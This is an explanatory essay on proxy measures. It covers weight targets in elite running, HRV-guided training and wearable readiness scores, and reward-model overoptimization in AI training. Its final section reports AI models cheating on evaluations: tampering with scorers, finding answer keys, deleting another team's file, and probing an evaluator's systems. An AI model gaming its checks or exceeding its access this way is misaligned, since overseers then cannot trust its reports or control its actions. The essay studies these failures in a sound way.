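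### Mary Cain at the Nike Oregon Project

Mary Cain was the first American high-school girl to run 800 metres in under two minutes. From 2013 to 2016 she trained with the Nike Oregon Project, an elite running group coached by Alberto Salazar. In an NPR interview, *In her new memoir, Mary Cain explains why she left pro running* (Summers, 2026), Cain said that Salazar wanted her to reach a particular weight. As she got lighter she felt cold all the time, lost hair and developed back and stomach pain. Years later she realized that the stomach pain had been hunger. She also broke bones, according to GBH's *Nike to investigate Mary Cain's claims of abuse* (2019).

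Cain says that in 2015 she told Salazar and the team's sports psychologist she was having suicidal thoughts, and that they replied they were tired and wanted to go to bed. Salazar denies her claims and says he always meant to support her. Nike says its review found no report of this to the company at the time. Cain left the group in 2016, after her parents urged her to put her health before running.

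Mary Cain made her account public in November 2019, and several former teammates supported it. Nike promised to investigate. It had closed the Oregon Project the month before, after Salazar received a four-year doping ban. In July 2021 the US Center for SafeSport, which handles abuse cases in American Olympic sport, banned him for life over allegations of physical and sexual abuse. He appealed and lost, according to Marathon Handbook's *Mary Cain Lawsuit Against Nike And Alberto Salazar Settled*. Cain sued him and Nike for $20 million in 2021, and the parties settled in 2023, leaving the disputed facts undecided. Irish Examiner's *Nike and Salazar settle $20m lawsuit alleging abuse of US track prodigy* reports that they did not release the terms.

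Cain never fulfilled her early promise as a professional. It is unclear how much underfuelling contributed, because by her own account Salazar was also humiliating her, and many teenage prodigies stop improving anyway. Her case does show how much authority a weight target can have when it comes from a famous coach. Cain was 16 or 17 when she joined, and she thought Salazar was the greatest coach in the world.

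### Body scans at the University of Oregon

Robert Johnson, head coach at the University of Oregon, relied on blood tests, hydration tests and DEXA scans, which use X-rays to measure bone density, muscle and fat, to monitor his runners. The team won 14 national titles under him. He once said that "a good mathematician probably could be a good track coach", according to a UO Matters article of the same title.

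In October 2021 six women who had left the team told The Oregonian that its "data-driven approach" to weight and body fat had made them feel devalued and at risk of eating disorders. Bleacher Report's *Former Oregon Athletes Allege Body-Shaming Within Women's Track and Field Program* summarizes their account. KTVB reports that the team required a scan three times a year and that five of the six left with college eligibility remaining. An opinion piece in FasterSkier adds that athletes above the staff's body-fat threshold had to do extra training. That would have increased both the energy they used and the pressure to eat less.

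Katie Rainsberger, another former Oregon runner, told Runner's World that staff encouraged her to lose weight even though the team's nutritionist knew that her periods had stopped. She blames the dietary restrictions for a season in which she could not run for nearly five months. The order of events in her account matches the medical theory, though her injuries could have had other causes.

The titles don't show that the scans helped, because Oregon recruits some of the best young runners in the country, and a team can keep winning while individual runners get hurt, as long as new recruits replace them. The DEXA machine was probably quite accurate. The problem was that coaches used its results to decide how runners should look and train.

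### Taking the number away from coaches

Oregon's athletic department recommended in 2020 that coaches stop emphasizing weight and body fat. Steinbach reports in *U. of Oregon Coaches Can No Longer Track Athletes' Weight, Body Fat* that the university made this a requirement in late October 2021, days after the story appeared. Athletes may still choose a scan, but only they, a dietitian and medical staff may see the result. Coaches may never suggest that an athlete gain or lose weight.

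The IOC panel's 2023 recommendations are similar. Staff should get an athlete's consent before measuring body composition, keep the results confidential and screen first for eating problems. For athletes under 18, staff should normally measure it only for medical reasons, and exceptions need a guardian's consent. If these recommendations had existed and been followed when Cain joined the Oregon Project, they would have ruled out a weight target. They are advisory, so they take effect only if sports organizations adopt them.

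Practice was already changing. Mathisen and colleagues surveyed 125 practitioners in 26 countries in 2022 and compared their answers with those from a similar 2013 survey.

| Practice or opinion | 2013 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitians or nutritionists take the measurements | 54% | 78% |
| Staff report body-fat percentage | 68% | 46% |
| Staff measure athletes at least every four weeks | 18% | 5% |
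| Respondent sees problems with the focus on body composition | 69% | 78% |

Coaches were no longer the most common source of requests for the measurements, but 57 percent of respondents still named them. The survey reached practitioners through social media and email lists, so it probably over-represents people who care about the subject.

Coaches lose little if they can't see runners' weights, since they can judge who will run fast at least as well from training records and race results. Hiding the weights won't stop a coach from commenting on how a runner looks. Medical staff still need them, because unexplained weight loss can be a sign of illness, but they can't rely on weight alone, as the swimmers showed. According to Ihalainen and colleagues, even regular bleeding doesn't prove that a runner's hormones are normal, so a team that replaced the weight chart with a period tracker could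 still miss some underfuelled runners.

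## Training by heart rate variability, and by readiness and sleep scores

Many endurance athletes use heart rate variability (HRV) to judge how well they have recovered from training. Some compare each morning's value with their own recent values and postpone a hard session when it looks unusual. Others use an app that combines HRV, sleep and other signals into a single "readiness" or "recovery" score, with a formula the manufacturer keeps secret. Researchers have tested the first method in about a dozen small trials, which show no loss of performance and perhaps a small gain, but they have hardly tested the app scores.

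### Measuring heart rate variability

Heartbeats are unevenly spaced partly because the vagus nerve slows the heart more when a person breathes out than when they breathe in. When the nerve is less active, the beats become more evenly spaced. This often happens after hard training, but illness and alcohol have the same effect.

Most researchers and manufacturers measure the variation with the root mean square of successive differences (RMSSD). They take the difference between each interval and the next, square the differences, average them and take the square root:

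RMSSD = √[(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*ₙ²) / *n*]

Suppose five intervals last 1,000, 1,040, 990, 1,030 and 1,000 milliseconds. The differences between successive intervals are 40, −50, 40 and −30, and their squares average 1,650. The RMSSD is the square root of that average, about 41 milliseconds. A real recording lasts a minute or more, and many devices record all night. A value of 41 may be low for one runner and high for another, so a runner can learn little from it until she knows her usual range.

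### The baseline and the rule

Granero-Gallegos, González-Quílez and colleagues (2020) describe the usual procedure in *HRV-Based Training for Improving VO2max in Endurance Athletes*. An athlete measures her HRV for about four weeks to establish an average and a normal range around it. She then does her hard sessions when her HRV is within that range and switches to easy training or rest when it is not.

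Trials differ widely in the baselines and limits they use. Manresa-Rocamora, Sarabia and colleagues (2021) reviewed eight trials in *Heart Rate Variability-Guided Training for Enhancing Cardiac-Vagal Modulation*. Four compared a single day's value with a rolling baseline updated daily, and four compared an average of several days with a fixed baseline. Some set the limit one standard deviation below the average, and others set limits half a standard deviation either side of it.

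These choices affect how often an athlete rests unnecessarily. Suppose a runner's recovery never changes and her daily HRV varies at random around her average. If she eases off whenever a single morning's reading is more than half a standard deviation below that average, she will do so on 31 percent of days and could miss nearly a third of her hard sessions. The average of seven mornings varies less, by a factor of √7, and falls below the same limit only 9 percent of the time.

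A high HRV can also be a warning. In *Heart rate variability–guided endurance training*, Schaffarczyk and Sperlich (2026) point out that HRV has risen both in athletes who were getting faster and in athletes who were overreaching, whose performance had temporarily dropped after too much hard training. An athlete who only tries to raise her HRV could therefore mistake exhaustion for progress, so some researchers treat values above the normal range as abnormal too.

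A moving baseline can miss a slow decline, a gap much like the workload ratio's. Suppose a runner's HRV falls by 0.15 standard deviations every week, and she compares each week with the average of the previous four. That average is centred two and a half weeks back, so the current week is 2.5 × 0.15 = 0.375 standard deviations below it, within the limit of 0.5. After 20 weeks her HRV has dropped by three standard deviations without triggering a warning. A fixed baseline would have flagged the decline in the fourth week, but it goes out of date as an athlete's fitness changes. Schaffarczyk and Sperlich say researchers have not agreed on how often to update it.

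### What the trials found

Two meta-analyses from 2021, one by Manresa-Rocamora's team and one by Düking's, pooled largely the same small trials. Düking's, *Monitoring and adapting endurance training on the basis of heart rate variability*, covered eight studies and 198 participants. Both compared HRV-guided training with a plan fixed in advance and expressed the difference in standard deviations.

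| Outcome | Düking's review (95% interval) | Manresa-Rocamora's review (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Endurance performance | 0.08 (−0.21 to 0.37) | 0.20 (−0.09 to 0.48) |
| Maximum oxygen uptake | 0.17 (−0.05 to 0.39) | 0.13 |
| Submaximal physiology, such as the speed at which breathing becomes laboured | 0.30 (0.03 to 0.56) | 0.26 (−0.05 to 0.57) |
| HRV itself | not pooled | 0.50 (0.09 to 0.91) |

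(The abstract of Düking's review prints the intervals for performance and oxygen uptake the wrong way round. Each fits the other outcome's average and p-value, so the table swaps them.)

An effect of 0.30 means that the average HRV-guided athlete would do better than about 62 percent of athletes on a fixed plan. Düking's 0.08 for performance corresponds to 53 percent, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Granero-Gallegos and colleagues had earlier reported a statistically significant benefit for oxygen uptake. Manresa-Rocamora and colleagues object that this result came from comparing each group with its own starting level, which is weaker evidence than comparing the groups directly. The gap between the groups in that earlier analysis was 0.19, close to the later estimates.

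The largest effect in the table is on HRV, the proxy itself. This is expected when athletes adjust their training to a number, especially as most HRV-guided groups did fewer moderate or hard sessions than the others. A coach would conclude from the athletes' HRV that the method worked well, but would hardly notice a difference in their race times.

Still, getting similar results from less hard training is a benefit. Düking's team also found fewer athletes whose performance failed to improve. That would matter to a coach, but in a trial of 20 or 30 people, a few unlucky test days can make an athlete look like a "non-responder" or hide a real one.

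The trials were short, at two to eight weeks, and only one of the eight blinded the people who tested the athletes. Testers who know which group an athlete is in may encourage some athletes more than others.

### Adjusting the load up as well as down

Nuuttila, Nummela and colleagues (2022) ran a longer trial in Finland, reported in *Individualized Endurance Training Based on Recovery and Training Status in Recreational Runners*. They randomly assigned 40 recreational runners to a fixed programme or to one that the researchers adjusted every Monday and Thursday. After three weeks of preparation, both groups spent six weeks building up their training volume and six weeks on hard intervals.

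The adjustments depended on three measures. A watch recorded HRV at night, and the researchers compared it with a range of half a standard deviation either side of a rolling four-week average. The runners rated their fatigue and muscle soreness each morning. The researchers also calculated an index of running speed at a given heart rate, which falls when a runner's heart beats faster at the same pace.

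The individually adjusted group improved its 10-kilometre time by 6.2 percent and the fixed group by 2.9 percent, a clear difference (*p* = 0.002). Maximum treadmill speed rose by 4.0 and 3.0 percent respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. Total training time was about the same in both groups. Ten of the 40 runners dropped out or were excluded, six of them from the fixed group, so the groups compared were not quite the ones the researchers had randomized.

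Some of the benefit may have come from letting runners who were coping well do more, and rest does not seem to have been the main advantage. The researchers cut the load at only 10 percent of the decision points and raised it at 35 percent. In the interval period, runners in the adjusted group did 10 to 25 hard sessions, while everyone on the fixed plan did 13 or 14. The trial can't show how much HRV contributed, because the researchers never tested it without the other two measures.

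They also kept the exact rule secret to stop the runners from manipulating the results. A runner who knew that a high soreness rating would cancel her intervals might well have reported less soreness. Most people who train with an app at home know at least roughly what will raise their score.

The trial also helps to convert the meta-analyses' results into minutes and seconds. The standard deviation of these runners' 10-kilometre times was about 14 percent of the average. If the same held elsewhere, the effect of 0.20 on performance in Manresa-Rocamora's review would be nearly 3 percent, or almost a minute and a half for someone who runs 10 kilometres in 50 minutes. Most runners would welcome that gain. The interval includes zero, so the trials can't show whether the gain is real, but they don't rule it out.

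### Heart rate variability against race pace

In *Performance and Physiological Effects of Race Pace-Based versus Heart Rate Variability-Guided Training*, Ranieri, Casada and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 28 recreational runners to six weeks of training guided by heart rate (nine runners), race pace (nine), or heart rate combined with daily heart rate variability (ten).

RP stands for race pace. MedPath's *Effects of Race Pace Based Approach in Recreational Runners*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes how the researchers timed each runner over 7 kilometres and set training zones as percentages of the runner's speed. Easy running was below 80 percent of race pace, moderate running 80 to 95 percent, and hard running above 95 percent. After waking, the HRV group took a one-minute measurement with a phone app and answered questions about sleep and soreness. The app combined the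 measurement and answers into the day's guidance.

| Group | Runners | Main gains reported within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Race pace | 9 | Faster 7-kilometre time (effect size 1.07), higher maximum aerobic speed, less body fat |
| HRV with heart rate | 10 | Higher speed at the second breathing threshold (effect size 1.34), larger gains in oxygen uptake and speed at the first threshold, more body fat |
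| Heart rate only | 9 | No outcome on which the researchers single it out |

Ranieri's team concluded that race pace is a good way to improve performance and that HRV is valuable for physiological markers. But they found no significant interaction between group and time, so the changes in the three groups did not differ reliably. A significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another do not show that the first method is better, since the two gains may be nearly the same size. With nine or ten runners in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 standard deviations or more. Detecting an effect of 0.20 would take nearly 400 runners in each group, about four times as many people as in all eight trials in the meta-analyses combined.

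The comparison also favoured race pace in one respect, because the race-pace group's zones came from the same 7-kilometre test that the researchers later used to measure performance. Those runners had therefore practised at speeds tied to the test. The total time, distance and time in each zone were meant to be the same for every group, so HRV could affect when a runner did her hard sessions but hardly how many she did, which removed one of the method's main claimed advantages.

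The trial gives little support to the idea that HRV-guided training makes improvements more uniform. Race times varied least between runners in the race-pace group, although the HRV group was more uniform in oxygen uptake and the second threshold.

### Scores with secret formulas

A composite score is a single number that a device calculates from several signals. In early 2025, ten leading makers of watches, rings and bands offered 14 such scores for general health, including Garmin's Body Battery, Oura's Readiness Score and WHOOP's Recovery. Twelve scores used HRV, eleven used resting heart rate, ten used physical activity and ten used sleep duration. Four used body temperature and two used breathing rate.

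None of the manufacturers publishes its formula. A few say which inputs count most. HRV reportedly makes up about 85 percent of WHOOP Recovery. Samsung's Energy Score includes the acute:chronic workload ratio, so some users are probably following the ratio without knowing it.

Scores with similar names are not interchangeable, because the manufacturers sample HRV at different times of night, combine it with different inputs and label the result differently.

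| Score | When the device samples HRV | What a score of 70 means |
|---|---|---|
| Fitbit Daily Readiness | Longest sleep of more than three hours | High |
| Garmin Training Readiness | Throughout the night | Moderate |
| Oura Readiness | Throughout the night | Good |
| WHOOP Recovery | Mostly the last period of deep sleep | Green, the top band |

A manufacturer can also change its formula. *Linking Attainment of Wearable-Derived Sleep and Physical Activity Recommendations with Cardiometabolic Biomarkers* (2026) notes that in April 2025 WHOOP added consistency, efficiency and stress to its Sleep Performance score, one of the inputs to Recovery. A user's score could therefore have changed that month even if her sleep had not. Researchers sometimes try to infer a formula. *Recovery and Readiness Monitoring Using Wearable Technology* followed twelve young triathletes with Oura rings for three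 months and used regression to describe the components of the Readiness Score.

Many scores probably count the same problem twice. A short night usually lowers HRV the next morning. If a formula takes off 10 points for the short sleep and 10 for the low HRV, a runner loses 20 points for one bad night. Another runner whose HRV stays normal after the same short night still loses 10, although her body seems to have coped. Including both signals may still be reasonable, because sleep may affect concentration or mood in ways that HRV doesn't reflect. A statistician could use data on later performance to work out how much each signal should count, but outsiders can't tell whether any manufacturer has done this.

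There is little independent evidence that the scores measure what their names suggest. In a small 2023 study of elite swimmers, those with higher HRV reported less stress (a correlation of −0.46), but WHOOP's Recovery score was not significantly related to reported stress. This may be a poor test of the score, because WHOOP compares each person with their own baseline. The score may track one swimmer from day to day without showing which swimmers in the squad are more stressed.

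Dutch police officers who wore Garmin devices often found that the stress readings did not match how they felt. Wearing the devices still slightly improved their well-being and awareness of stress, so a score can be useful even when its accuracy is doubtful.

### Why a high score is a poor goal for training

A score can guide training without becoming the goal. WHOOP, for example, recommends more Strain, its measure of the day's cardiovascular effort, when the morning Recovery score is higher. A user who follows this advice trains hard when her score is high and eases off when it is low, much as an athlete guided by a spreadsheet of HRV values does. If she instead tries to keep the score high every day, the easiest way is to train less.

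Banister's model of training, the source of the workload ratio, shows how much that could cost. Suppose each day's load adds equally to fitness and fatigue, but fitness fades with a time constant of 42 days and fatigue with one of 7 days. An athlete who has trained at a constant daily load *w* for many months then has

fitness = *w* / (1 − e^(−1/42)) = 42.5*w*

fatigue = *w* / (1 − e^(−1/7)) = 7.5*w*

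Suppose an app shows a readiness score of 100 minus fatigue, and fatigue counts double against the athlete's performance on race day. If she rests for the week before the race, her fitness falls to 85 percent of its former level and her fatigue to 37 percent.

| Daily load | Readiness score during training | Race performance (points above an untrained person) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 62 | 152 |
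| 10 | 25 | 305 |

Halving her training from 10 to 5 raises the athlete's readiness score from 25 to 62 and halves her gain on race day. She would get a perfect score by never training. The model is exaggerated because it assumes that more training always helps, whereas a runner who is already doing too much would gain from easing off. But she can't use the score to find out whether she is doing too much, because it falls with every increase in load.

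Real scores are less crude, and several compare users with their own baselines. But most also count recent activity directly, so an athlete can lose points for yesterday's intervals even if her HRV is normal this morning. If she treats the lower score as a warning, she will ease off after sessions that were meant to tire her. Chasing the score may still help outside training, for example by persuading her to drink less alcohol or go to bed earlier.

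### Whether following a score makes athletes slower

No trial appears to have shown that following a readiness, recovery or sleep score lowered athletic performance. The harm described above is a prediction from how training works, and researchers have hardly tested it, since few trials have asked athletes to follow a commercial score.

The closest test favoured using the score. Schaffarczyk and Sperlich describe an earlier trial in which Nuuttila's group used a proprietary recovery score, calculated from heart rate and HRV, to decide when runners moved on between blocks of hard training. Nuuttila and colleagues report that maximum treadmill speed improved by 5.1 percent in the guided group and 2.7 percent in runners on a fixed plan. However, the researchers applied the score to a programme full of hard sessions, and nobody asked the runners to keep it high.

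Just seeing a score seems to change how runners feel more than how fast they run. In *Are Predictive Metrics by Wearables “Unproductive”?*, Carnes (2026) had 19 recreational runners complete three 5-kilometre time trials. Before each trial, they wore what they believed was a prototype device. It gave no feedback before one trial and a scripted message that their recovery was good or poor before the other two. Their finishing times did not differ significantly.

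The runners rated their readiness at 76 millimetres on a line scale after good news and 67 after bad news. After good news, they also rated their completed run higher, ran the fourth kilometre about five seconds faster and found the second kilometre easier.

So a runner who skips a race or a hard session because of a poor score may be giving up a run that would have gone normally. But Carnes's messages were fake and unrelated to the runners' real recovery. The experiment can't show whether a runner whose score is really low should stay at home, or what happens to someone who follows the scores for a season.

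A direct test would randomly assign runners to a fixed plan, a published HRV rule or a commercial score, record how much hard training each group did, and time them over the same distance after several months. If the runners who followed the score trained less and improved less, that would be the first real support for the worry about chasing readiness scores.

### Sleep scores and the worry about sleep

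Sleep trackers are much better at detecting whether a person is asleep than at identifying sleep stages. A watch or ring infers sleep from movement and heart rate, while a sleep laboratory records electrical activity in the brain. *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research* (2026) reports that wearables correctly identify at least 95 percent of sleep in many studies and agree with the laboratory more than 90 percent of the time on whether a person is asleep. For individual stages, such as deep sleep, they detect only about 50 to 86 percent, and they tend to mistake lying awake for light sleep.

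Even the 90 percent agreement is less impressive than it looks. If someone sleeps for seven of their eight hours in bed, a device that labelled every minute as sleep would match the laboratory 87.5 percent of the time, despite missing the entire hour the person was awake.

In 2017 Kelly Baron and colleagues used three patients' cases to introduce the term "orthosomnia" for an unhealthy preoccupation with perfect sleep data. *Development of a scale for measuring orthosomnia* (2025) describes those patients as preoccupied with tracking their sleep and tired during the day. Three cases show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. They also don't show whether the trackers caused it, since people who already worry about sleep are probably more likely to buy one.

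It is still hard to estimate how common orthosomnia is. In *Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample* (2024), the researchers expected 3 to 5 percent of people to be affected. They combined questionnaires on anxiety and sleep worries with data on who used a wearable. This method identifies people who both worry and track, but it can't show which came first. The 2025 scale is an attempt to measure the preoccupation itself, and its developers note that studies have found both good and bad effects of sleep tracking.

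Chasing a sleep score could plausibly make sleep worse. Pham (2026), in *Orthosomnia*, argues that sleep depends on not trying too hard. A person who watches the clock and worries about tomorrow's score becomes more alert and finds it harder to fall asleep. Runners, by contrast, usually do run faster when they try harder, at least for a while.

Experiments with false sleep feedback give mixed results. Gavriloff and colleagues (2018) gave people with insomnia made-up reports of the previous night's sleep, supposedly from a wrist tracker. Those told they had slept badly felt sleepier and more tired during the day than those told they had slept well. Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, gave 54 healthy sleepers a false good or poor score and told them it reflected their usual sleep. The poor score did not make their minds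 more active at bedtime or worsen the sleep they reported.

The two results are compatible. People with insomnia may take bad news about their sleep more seriously. Also, one experiment measured how people felt during the day, while the other measured how they felt at bedtime and how they slept. Robson's pilot was small enough to miss a modest effect. Neither experiment measured athletic performance. A bad sleep score may make an athlete's day worse without making her slower, as bad readiness news did for Carnes's runners.

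The review *Pyjamas, Polysomnography and Professional Athletes* (2023) reports that athletes commonly become fixated on their trackers' output and stressed about their sleep stages, which the devices measure worst. A coach could reasonably tell them to look only at how long they slept.

Coaches who also collect morning questionnaires should ask athletes how they feel before the athletes see their scores. In Carnes's experiment, a fake message changed runners' ratings of their own readiness by about ten points out of a hundred. If athletes see the score first, their answers will partly reflect it, and staff who compare the two will mistake them for independent signs of fatigue.

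## What happens when AI systems are trained on imperfect measures

AI researchers can control how hard they optimize a model for a score and measure its quality as they go. In several of their experiments, quality rose at first and then fell while the score kept rising. Current models also earn high scores by cheating, at rates from under 1 percent to more than half of test runs. Nobody has run a comparable optimization experiment on athletes, gradually pushing a runner harder to raise her readiness score to see when her race times start to suffer.

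### How a model learns from a score

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Developers then refine it over many rounds of reinforcement learning. In each round, the model writes several responses to a prompt, each response gets a score called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score is wrong, nothing else in the round corrects it.

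People can supply the scores, but they are slow and expensive, so developers usually train a reward model to predict human judgments. People look at two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. If the reward model gives the responses scores of *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance that a person will prefer a given response, a one-point lead means 73 percent, and a two-point lead means 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions match people's choices as closely as possible. It can then score any number of responses that no person has read. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also includes a standard penalty that grows as the trained model moves away from a reference model.

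Other rewards don't need a model of human taste. For programming tasks, the reward often depends on whether the code passes automatic tests. For open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, developers may write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a second language model mark which ones a response meets. These rewards are proxies too. For example, a program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover.

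Developers can also optimize a score without training the model. In best-of-*n* selection, the model writes *n* responses and a program keeps the one with the highest score. A larger *n* optimizes the score more strongly.

### Overoptimization with a simulated judge

To find out when further optimization stops helping, researchers need to know the true quality of many responses. Human ratings would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They called it the "gold" model and defined its scores as the truth. They used it to label pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of those comparisons, and then optimized a language model against each proxy while recording both the proxy's score and the gold model's score.

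They measured optimization by how far the model had moved from its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(*y*) is the starting model's probability of giving response *y*, and π(*y*) is the optimized model's, then

KL = Σ π(*y*) × log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*))

The sum runs over all possible responses, and the logarithm is natural. A model that started with 1,000 equally likely responses and now gives only 500 of them, all equally often, has a KL divergence of log 2 = 0.69. Gao's team defined the distance *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, here 0.83.

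For best-of-*n* selection, they could calculate the distance exactly. Rank the possible responses by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The best of *n* has rank *u* with density *nu*^(*n*−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The true reward, measured from the starting model's average, followed the curve

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. α sets how fast quality rises at the start, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The slope is α − 2β*d*, which is positive at first and reaches zero at

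*d* = α / (2β)

The true reward peaks here at α²/(4β). At twice this distance the gain is gone, and beyond that the model is worse than when it started.

With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, and the curve gives these values:

| Responses to choose from (*n*) | Distance *d* | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
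| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten responses. Going from 147 to 60,000 responses takes about 400 times as much computing and loses a third of the gain. The proxy score never falls as the number of responses (*n*) grows, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress. The researchers chose their formula from data up to *n* = 1,000 and tested its predictions up to 60,000.

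Reinforcement learning followed a different curve:

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here the slope is α − β − β log *d*, so the true reward peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). If α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at *d* = 2.72, with a true reward of 1.36. The gain falls to zero at e times the peak distance. Gao's team notes that the formula can't hold near *d* = 0, because its slope there is infinite. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger distance than best-of-*n* for the same gain, so a given distance doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in both methods.

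Larger reward models and more training data both raised the highest true reward that optimization could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Penalizing that distance did not improve the trade-off in these experiments and worked much like stopping early.

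Gao's team attributed the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores long after the extra words have stopped helping. The team thought adversarial failure played no part because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a score deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

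Unlike human raters, who can be fooled, the gold model makes no mistakes, because its scores are defined as the truth. In an earlier experiment on learning from human feedback, a robotic hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reward model trained on such ratings would have errors that could not occur in Gao's experiment.

### What later experiments found

Gao's team could not find a simple rule for how the peak true reward depends on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. The MIT researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the peak true reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

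Choosing the best of many AI responses resembles a club signing the fittest of its trialists. Ranking 100 responses by comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons, and the best is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical response. Ranking 1,000 takes about 500,000 comparisons, and the best is on average 3.2 standard deviations better. A hundredfold increase in data therefore raises the best response's advantage by about 30 percent. Optimizing the model further than the data can support brings no further gain and risks overoptimization.

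The rule fitted the results closely, but so did a plain logarithm, and the logarithm fitted one noisy dataset slightly better. The diminishing returns are therefore more certain than the exact formula. The researchers also used a simulated judge and tested only best-of-*n* and an idealized version of reinforcement learning.

Some training methods skip the reward model and learn directly from people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell with these methods too. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a quadratic curve, the shape Gao found for best-of-*n*, fitted about equally well.

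In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using a weaker language model to grade answers against rubrics. Every 20 training steps, they tested the model on a separate benchmark and had both this judge and a stronger one grade its answers. On the medical benchmark, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the weaker judge climbed to 72 percent. On the science benchmark, the score from the stronger judge fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

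The stronger judge can also be wrong, but if it were merely too strict, its scores would be lower throughout and wouldn't start falling while the other judge's rose. The gap also can't be explained by the models specializing in the training questions, because both judges marked the same answers to the same test questions. Yang's team thinks the models learned templates. For instance, a model that opens every answer with a tidy summary can satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" whatever the answer contains.

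*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines its reference score more carefully. It counts a criterion as met only if three leading models from different companies all agree. These models match human graders about as well as human graders match one another, so they can still be wrong.

Optimizing an imperfect score doesn't always reduce quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. Every number is wrong, but the ranking of responses is still correct, so optimizing the proxy does no harm. Depending on where the errors lie, quality can also rise throughout as optimization continues, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that average accuracy matters less than accuracy among the best responses, where strong optimization ends up.

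Quality can also improve overall while one kind of error gets worse. In *CriticHack* (2026), simulated robots trained on a learned visual reward succeeded at their task more often, but a specific failure also became more common. A valid proxy in sport can similarly leave out a harm. The researchers found the problem because they measured that failure directly in the simulator. They would have missed it if they had looked only for a decline in overall success.

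### Cheating on tasks

Nothing in Gao's experiments suggests that the models were working against the scorer, but by 2025 some models were. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that several models had tampered with the scoring of a task or found the answer used to check their work. The models received no reward during these tests, so METR infers that they had learned this behavior in training.

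METR had the most data on OpenAI's o3, and found cheating in 0.7 percent of its runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one of those tasks o3 cheated in every run. The model could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which may have made cheating easier and more obvious. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder. METR read the suspicious runs by hand but probably missed some cases, because its two detection methods did not flag the same runs.

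Misunderstanding the task does not explain all of this. After one such attempt, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan matched what the user wanted, and o3 answered no every time. Telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. People paid to do METR's tasks, with a bonus for high scores, were caught using such tricks only once, but they had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

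Some models learn to cheat much less readily than others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training open models on about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole. Models from the Qwen 3 family learned to cheat very slowly unless the researchers asked them to look for loopholes. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models extended their cheating to new problems much more readily.

Gray Swan, a security company, tested 20 recent models on 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks and published the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for more of the models.

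| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its true rate could be close to that of GPT-6.2 Sol or Gemini 4 Neon. The difference between the top and bottom rates is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, which is careless and harmful but differs from tampering with a score.

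The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it checked tried to cheat on some of its cybersecurity tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear link between capability and cheating, and the institute concludes that training methods matter as much as ability. When a setup error made one task impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert.

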